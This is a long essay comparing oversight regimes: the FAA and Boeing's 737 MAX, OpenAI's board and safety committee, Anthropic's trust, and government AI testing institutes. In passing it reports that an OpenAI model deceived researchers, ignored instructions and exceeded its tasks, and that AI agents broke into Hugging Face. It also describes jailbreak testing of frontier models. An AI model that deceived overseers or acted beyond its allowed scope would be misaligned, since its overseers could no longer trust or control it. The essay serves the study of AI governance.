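The reviewers thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, not for this purpose. A layperson probably wouldn't have noticed that, but an experienced FAA engineer might have. The FAA itself had planned to approve the two main safety analyses covering MCAS, but it handed approval of both to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

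### What the FAA was told

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make MCAS sound minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to their minutes, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was new. A Boeing delegate, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to the plan.

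Boeing later told the House committee that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly mentioned it to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that some documents did so, but Boeing had spread the details across many documents and briefings for different FAA offices. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the documents Boeing submitted for certification would not have shown FAA engineers which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

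The removal of MCAS from the pilots' manual shows how badly this worked. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the manual. The official, who worked in the group that set training requirements, did not know about the redesign and agreed. FAA test pilots in another office knew about it because it affected their test flights, but they did not tell their colleagues. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew of the redesign that morning. Prosecutors later charged him with deceiving the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

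Some Boeing delegates knew of specific dangers. At least four knew about the test pilot's slow response, which Boeing recorded in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that any of them reported this to the FAA, and no rule required them to. In December 2015 a delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight the following June, a delegate raised concerns about bad sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly, but colleagues at Boeing dismissed these concerns.

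Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the MAX, had approved the redesign. He told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found that responding to it slowly was catastrophic. He said he had relied on his engineers' advice. His technical training had not helped him ask the right questions, and the FAA officials who depended on Boeing's summaries had even less direct access to the facts.

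### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor made MCAS push down the nose of a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft took off as Flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

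That December, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA had reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

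The FAA did not know enough about MCAS to prevent the first crash. By December, however, it had its own estimate of the danger and the legal power to ground the aircraft, so it is much harder to blame Boeing's silence for the aircraft staying in service after that.

### Why the FAA missed the danger

The international review was more cautious than PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), which summarised it as finding that the FAA "lacked the expertise to understand" MCAS. The review found that some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited experience, that there were only two technical staff for each Boeing programme, and that the FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. But it also suggested that the engineers might have lacked insight because they had not been involved. The reviewers believed that engineers who knew the details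 would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have revealed how dangerous MCAS could be. Asking what would happen if the only sensor in use failed did not require rare expertise.

FAA managers overruled their own experts on other questions. FAA specialists worried that fragments from a damaged engine might cut the MAX's rudder cable. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted at least 18 FAA officials who recommended against accepting the design, but managers accepted it. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the removal of some lightning protection from the wings of another airliner, the 787. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without it. The company appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. These cases support the committee's charge of regulatory capture, but neither issue caused the MAX crashes.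 There is no sign that FAA managers overruled an engineer who objected to MCAS before the first crash.

Pressure on the delegates is harder to assess. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The international reviewers also saw signs of pressure, but the committee did not show that fear kept any particular delegate quiet about MCAS. Boeing's procedures required delegates to try to settle problems inside the company before involving the FAA's experts, so even a delegate who felt no fear could leave the FAA uninformed by following them.

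The best-supported explanation is therefore that the FAA had people who could have judged MCAS, but none of them had all the facts. The shortage of engineers at the FAA contributed, because it led the agency to hand more of the work to Boeing and learn less about the aircraft.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international review, which the FAA had commissioned, gave much the same account of why the FAA knew so little about MCAS.

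### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA let the MAX fly again. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, and about later changes to them. The FAA must approve each new delegate and give delegates advisers from its own staff. Delegates can contact the FAA directly, and a company can be fined if its supervisors interfere with their work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical systems. The Act repealed the 2018 instruction to delegate everything in the manual.

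Most of these rules respond to something that went wrong with MCAS. Congress later relaxed another part of the law, which required modern cockpit alerting systems on any airliner the FAA certified after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two new versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

The law also created a panel of outside experts, which reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganised its delegates to protect them from interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them, for example through decisions about pay.

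On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without replacing the four bolts that held it in place, and Boeing had no record of the work. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its workers. It also criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in Boeing's record-keeping.

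This was a failure of manufacturing rather than design, so the new rules for certifying systems like MCAS would not have prevented it. The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 a month and put more inspectors in the factories. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

Boeing kept much of its certification authority. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's right to use delegates for another three years. Each finished aircraft also needs a separate certificate confirming that it is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

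### The case for delegation

Most aviation regulators delegate work to manufacturers, and commercial flying became very safe while they did so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and noted that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than a decade. The reviewers did not recommend ending delegation, and said that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

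That record is good evidence against banning delegation, but weaker evidence for the system that let Boeing choose its own delegates. Better engines, pilot training and air traffic control also made flying safer, and many airliners in service during those years predated the change. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the newer system, and the FAA had to ground both. It grounded the 787 in 2013 after its batteries caught fire or gave off smoke.

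Delegation seems to need a regulator with enough engineers to examine new and critical systems itself, and delegates who can take a concern to it without risking their careers. It also needs someone else to find out when the regulator is wrong. Aviation is unusually good at catching such mistakes. Flight recorders preserve evidence, and accident investigators who do not work for the regulator or the manufacturer publish what they find. Foreign regulators can ground an aircraft without waiting for the FAA. Airlines make so many flights that a dangerous flaw is likely to show up fairly soon, as it did 17 months after the MAX entered service. These safeguards exposed MCAS, but only after people had died, and the FAA did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash.

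## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

The FAA learned about MCAS mostly from Boeing. A company's directors are better placed than an outside regulator to oversee it, because the managers report to them and they can dismiss the chief executive if they don't trust what they hear. OpenAI's board did this to its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, almost a year after the company released ChatGPT. He had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

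### The board's legal powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, capped the profits they could earn, and put the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, but no duty to maximise profit. OpenAI warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

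The board had six members in November 2023, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. He was a director himself, as was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the world's best-known AI researchers; Adam D'Angelo, who had been Facebook's chief technology officer and ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Toner and McCauley could not have trained a frontier model, but few boards know as much about their company's product as this one did.

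### Five days in November

Much of what happened inside OpenAI became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that he confirmed at the trial that the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said most of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had not shown Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

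The directors dismissed Altman by video call on a Friday and made Murati interim chief executive. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*). Brockman resigned that day. Three others also left, including the director of research, according to a report cited in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI with computing power, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. It first responded that it remained committed to Murati and her team (O'Brien, 2023).

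Murati was soon working to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

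The employees also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Suppose an engineer's shares were worth $3 million if Altman returned and $1 million if he did not. If resigning meant losing the shares without compensation, the engineer would stay either way, and the board could ignore a threat to resign. But Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised jobs with matching pay to OpenAI's staff. If that promise was worth $2.5 million to the engineer, leaving was worth $1.5 million more than staying without Altman, so the threat became believable.

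Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo kept his seat on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

### What the outside directors did not know

Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed", according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for *The Verge*. Three of the directors at the time worked at OpenAI and presumably knew about the launch, but nobody had told her.

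Not telling the board about ChatGPT before its launch was defensible. No board needs to hear about every product, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, with a model much like one it already offered to software developers. Few people there expected it to become famous. But OpenAI's managers were deciding which launches the board needed to hear about, and they badly underestimated this one.

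Toner's more serious complaint was about safety. In a 2024 podcast interview she said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. The journalist Keach Hagey gives two examples in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. In late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting. The outside directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after the meeting.

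Toner could ask for proof of approval without any technical knowledge, but she had to know that a launch was coming and that a panel was supposed to approve it. In the Indian case, the directors found out only by luck.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. When Toner repeated her criticisms that May, Taylor cited the review to rebut them.

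The two accounts conflict less than Taylor suggested. Toner told the court that the board dismissed Altman over concerns about his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, which amounts to a breakdown of trust. But directors who can't trust what they are told about safety checks have a safety problem, even if no product has yet harmed anyone. OpenAI never published the full review, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers dealt with the incidents Toner described.

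Murati's testimony gives the old board some support. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her as saying that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". However, the accounts of Murati, Sutskever and Toner are not independent, since Sutskever's memo relied on Murati's evidence and the outside directors relied partly on the memo. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict didn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman, because the case was about Musk's claims.

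### Knowledge, information or power

Sutskever could have supplied any technical knowledge the outside directors lacked. They also lacked information, but they had enough to decide to dismiss the chief executive. They failed because they could not prevent his reinstatement.

This was harder because the directors' best evidence came from executives who would have to work with Altman if he returned, and the directors would not reveal it. The staff therefore heard a serious accusation with almost no evidence. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had worked at OpenAI for almost eight years, but his knowledge of AI evidently did not help him predict his colleagues' reaction.

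With better preparation, the board might have made Altman's dismissal last. It could have gained Microsoft's support, agreed on a long-term successor and published a summary of its evidence. But any of these steps might have alerted Altman, giving him time to rally the same employees and investors before the vote.

The directors could also have refused to give in. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission, according to Sutskever. That was a defensible reading of her legal duty, which was to humanity, not the company. But if OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would have continued the work at Microsoft, which already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and owned the computers OpenAI used.

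In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority comes from information. Altman's real authority also came from his ability to take the staff and the computing power with him. He would have had that ability even if all six directors had been experts in machine learning.

### The restructuring and the safety committee

OpenAI finished converting into a more ordinary company in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

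The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop the conversion. In return for not objecting, they obtained several promises. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation must keep a safety and security committee that can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own rules would allow the release. The committee's chair can attend meetings of the company's board but must not be a member. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

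The committee had four members at the time of the conversion. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had published research on defeating chatbots' safeguards. The others were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Kolter could judge much of the technical work himself and explain it to his colleagues.

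The committee's power is narrower than the 2023 board's, which probably makes it easier to use. The old board's strongest way to object was to dismiss a popular chief executive. The committee can hold back one model for a month, which may annoy the staff but would be very unlikely to make 700 of them resign.

Its independence is less certain. At first, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Taylor still chaired both boards in May 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). If the foundation's directors wanted to dismiss the company's board, they would therefore mostly be dismissing themselves.

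There is no public evidence that the committee has ever stopped a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether it had, he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI made several decisions the next year in which one might have expected the committee to take part. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. This meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards.

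Later that September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks during internal testing (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

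OpenAI presented this as the company's own decision, but the committee may still have influenced it. Managers who expect a refusal have a reason to withdraw a model first. Lupia and McCubbins similarly found that legislators who seem docile can have a lot of power. The committee could help outsiders judge whether it had any influence by publishing how many releases it had reviewed, delayed and stopped, which would reveal little about any model.

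The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff to tell it when a model is dangerous. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October three former employees published a letter disputing allegations about why OpenAI had fired them (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The dismissals involved safety staff who had helped investigate that July's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to raise concerns informally with a director.

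### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives outsiders a different kind of power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the company's directors and can remove them, as the company explained in its *Form S-1* (2026), the October filing to sell shares to the public. The trust's single share carries no right to profits and generally no other voting rights.

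Anthropic's existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. They serve one-year terms, own no part of the company, and are paid only for their work as trustees. The share price is therefore less likely to influence them than it was to influence Sutskever, who testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. But this arrangement doesn't ensure that the trustees are experts in AI. The original five included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, but he left in 2024 to work for the US government. More recent trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

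Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise the company, but unlike OpenAI's committee, they cannot hold back a model. If the directors ignored a danger, the trustees' main remedy would be to replace them and hope the new directors acted in time.

Even the trust's majority on the board depends on the trust keeping its seats filled. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority, as Kingston noted in an online discussion of the trust. By 7 October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was entitled to break ties. The shareholders'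 directors could therefore outvote the trust's until the trust filled the seat and restored its majority.

The trustees' rights to information seem modest given their responsibility. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it agreed to notify the trustees of actions that could significantly alter the company. Its 2024 safety policy also promised to send them its report on a model's dangerous capabilities before releasing the model. But Anthropic's own staff write those reports, and the company can change its policy. According to loops, the agreement governing the trust was not public before the filing, so outsiders could not check what else the trustees were entitled to see. The trust could depend less on management by employing a safety researcher whom Anthropic could not dismiss.

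Trustees would also have trouble showing that the directors had failed. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

Under the 2023 design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the required majority would increase over time as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

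The 2026 filing gives much of that power to Anthropic's seven co-founders. A company they own holds a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most questions other than the trust's directors. They keep this vote no matter how many of their ordinary shares they give away, and lose it only after the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's power has no end date but can still change. Employees get shares with a vote on a few matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

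There is a case for letting somebody outside an independent board remove its members. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to an independent board for the brand. In 2021 the brand announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements. Boycotts of Unilever followed, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next few months. The law professor Jesse Fried complained to Fortune (2026) that these directors could do whatever they wanted and "couldn't easily be removed". Anthropic's trustees could be wrong too, and outsiders could not vote them out because the trustees choose their own successors.

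But founders and employees are the people most likely to side with management. In 2023 Altman and OpenAI's staff defeated the board by threatening to leave, and on Mowshowitz's reading their counterparts at Anthropic could win a similar dispute by voting. Anthropic has given its main business partners shares that normally carry no votes, which limits their formal influence, but Microsoft had influence at OpenAI without a vote.

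## Government testing teams in Britain, the United States and the European Union

OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees depend on company staff to tell them when a model is dangerous. A government can instead hire its own specialists as civil servants, who test the models and report to ministers who are not experts. The state chooses and pays these testers, whereas Boeing chose and supervised the engineers who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Ministers still have to find reliable experts, but they can do so calmly, well before any dispute.

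### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose minister is usually a career politician.

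The government exempted the institute from the pay scales for other technical civil servants. In 2025 it advertised pay of £145,000 a year for its most senior researchers, more than half of it as a special allowance for technical talent. Frontier developers pay several times as much, so the institute also has to attract people who want to do public service or see new models early. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding.

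Some government testers came from the companies whose models they test. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose AI debate while at OpenAI, became the British institute's chief scientist. Of his two co-authors, Paul Christiano joined the American testing team and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. So few people know the field well that a government can hardly avoid hiring the developers' former colleagues, who may share some of the developers' blind spots.

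Companies give the institute access voluntarily. At Bletchley the leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test models before release, but in April 2024 *Politico* reported that most had not yet allowed it. Later that year the British and American teams jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had gone further, giving the British testers versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests and letting them switch off individual safeguards to see what each one contributed. A model's refusal to help make a virus doesn't show whether it could, so testers need a version that doesn't refuse.

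The institute measures what models can do by giving them graded tasks. In computer security, for example, it grades tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. It also tests safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on tests of more than 30 models, the institute said that the success rate on apprentice-level security tasks had risen from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50%. Its testers had found jailbreaks in every system they tried, but finding them was getting harder. One model took about 10 minutes to jailbreak, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

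Models have improved a great deal since then, but the units are still useful. A minister who knows nothing about programming can understand that breaking a safeguard took 40 times as long as before. She would still need the testers to explain that skilled people were the ones who took seven hours, and that anyone can use a jailbreak in seconds once it is published.

The British institute withheld the names of the models it tested when it published its first results in May 2024, but later began to name them. It gives away its testing software, so other researchers can build on its methods. Developers often describe its findings in the documents they publish with a new model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the British team but none discovered by the American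 team.

The institute cannot stop a model's release. The government said when it founded the institute that it would not be a regulator or declare any model safe. The institute's influence comes from its unusually good connections within government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. A warning from the institute would therefore probably reach somebody important, who would then have to persuade an American company or the American government to act on it.

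### The American centre and its three names

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He promised in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that standards would no longer limit innovators, but he kept the testing and told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

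The center's name changed again after a September 2026 order renamed AI "super intelligence", as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it was still CAISI during the disputes of summer 2026. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

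CAISI's access to models also depends on voluntary agreements. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed agreements with three frontier developers. The agreements gave CAISI access to models before and after release, and waived the terms of service that normally forbid customers to attack a model's safeguards. CAISI shared its results with the companies in confidence. It also chaired a taskforce where specialists from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and other agencies could pool what they knew about a model and pass it on to officials.

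CAISI did this on a very small budget. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. IFP, a think tank, estimated that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so CAISI's budget would have paid for about 43 of them and nothing else. IFP estimated that CAISI needed $84 million to do everything the administration had asked of it. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, CAISI would have $850 million.

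Pay is an obstacle too. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that new PhDs often earn twice the federal pay cap at AI companies, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Even so, Transformer reports that many people say CAISI has some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Christiano, its head of AI safety.

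The centre had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Frontier developers and other parts of the government had no legal duty to follow either director's advice.

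### The June order and the halt to publication

In April, Anthropic gave selected customers an early version of Mythos that could find unknown flaws in well-tested software and combine them into working attacks. This alarmed officials responsible for banks and other critical systems. On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, developers could choose to let the government examine their most capable models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

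The order gave the main technical job to other agencies. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide which models the reviews should cover. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

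A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd asked two White House officials to let the centre publish where possible. The halt seems to have been partial or temporary. NIST's website later listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In November, the centre asked for public comments on draft testing guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

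There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a bank would help criminals do the same. But secrecy also keeps the results from most of Congress. A few officials in the executive branch would control what legislators know about the models, much as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy controlled most of what other legislators knew about nuclear power in the 1960s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

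### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute and private testers helped the company attack those safeguards before launch. It says that they and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours on this and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

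Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government heard about it almost by accident, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did that day. He added that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him.

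On Friday 12 June officials told Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Amodei refused. Amodei had asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which summarises reporting by *Politico*. Shortly after 5 p.m. Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

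Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, while Anthropic said it had exposed only minor flaws that other models could also find. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could produce the same demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

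Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend, and Fall held technical meetings with them and government officials on Monday. On 26 June Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later he withdrew the controls altogether. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for judging either.

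### Who decided, and on whose advice

Lutnick had the formal authority because his department administers export controls, but it is less clear who had the real authority. According to Transformer, Lutnick mattered less than Bessent, Sacks and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, while Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) puts him at the centre of the dispute. Both accounts could be right about different stages. Bessent received Jassy's warning and argued with Amodei, and Lutnick signed the order and then oversaw the technical talks.

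NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names seven officials who took part in discussions before the controls. They included Bessent, who had run a hedge fund; Lutnick, who had run a financial services firm; the national cyber director; and several White House aides. None of the seven was from CAISI. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

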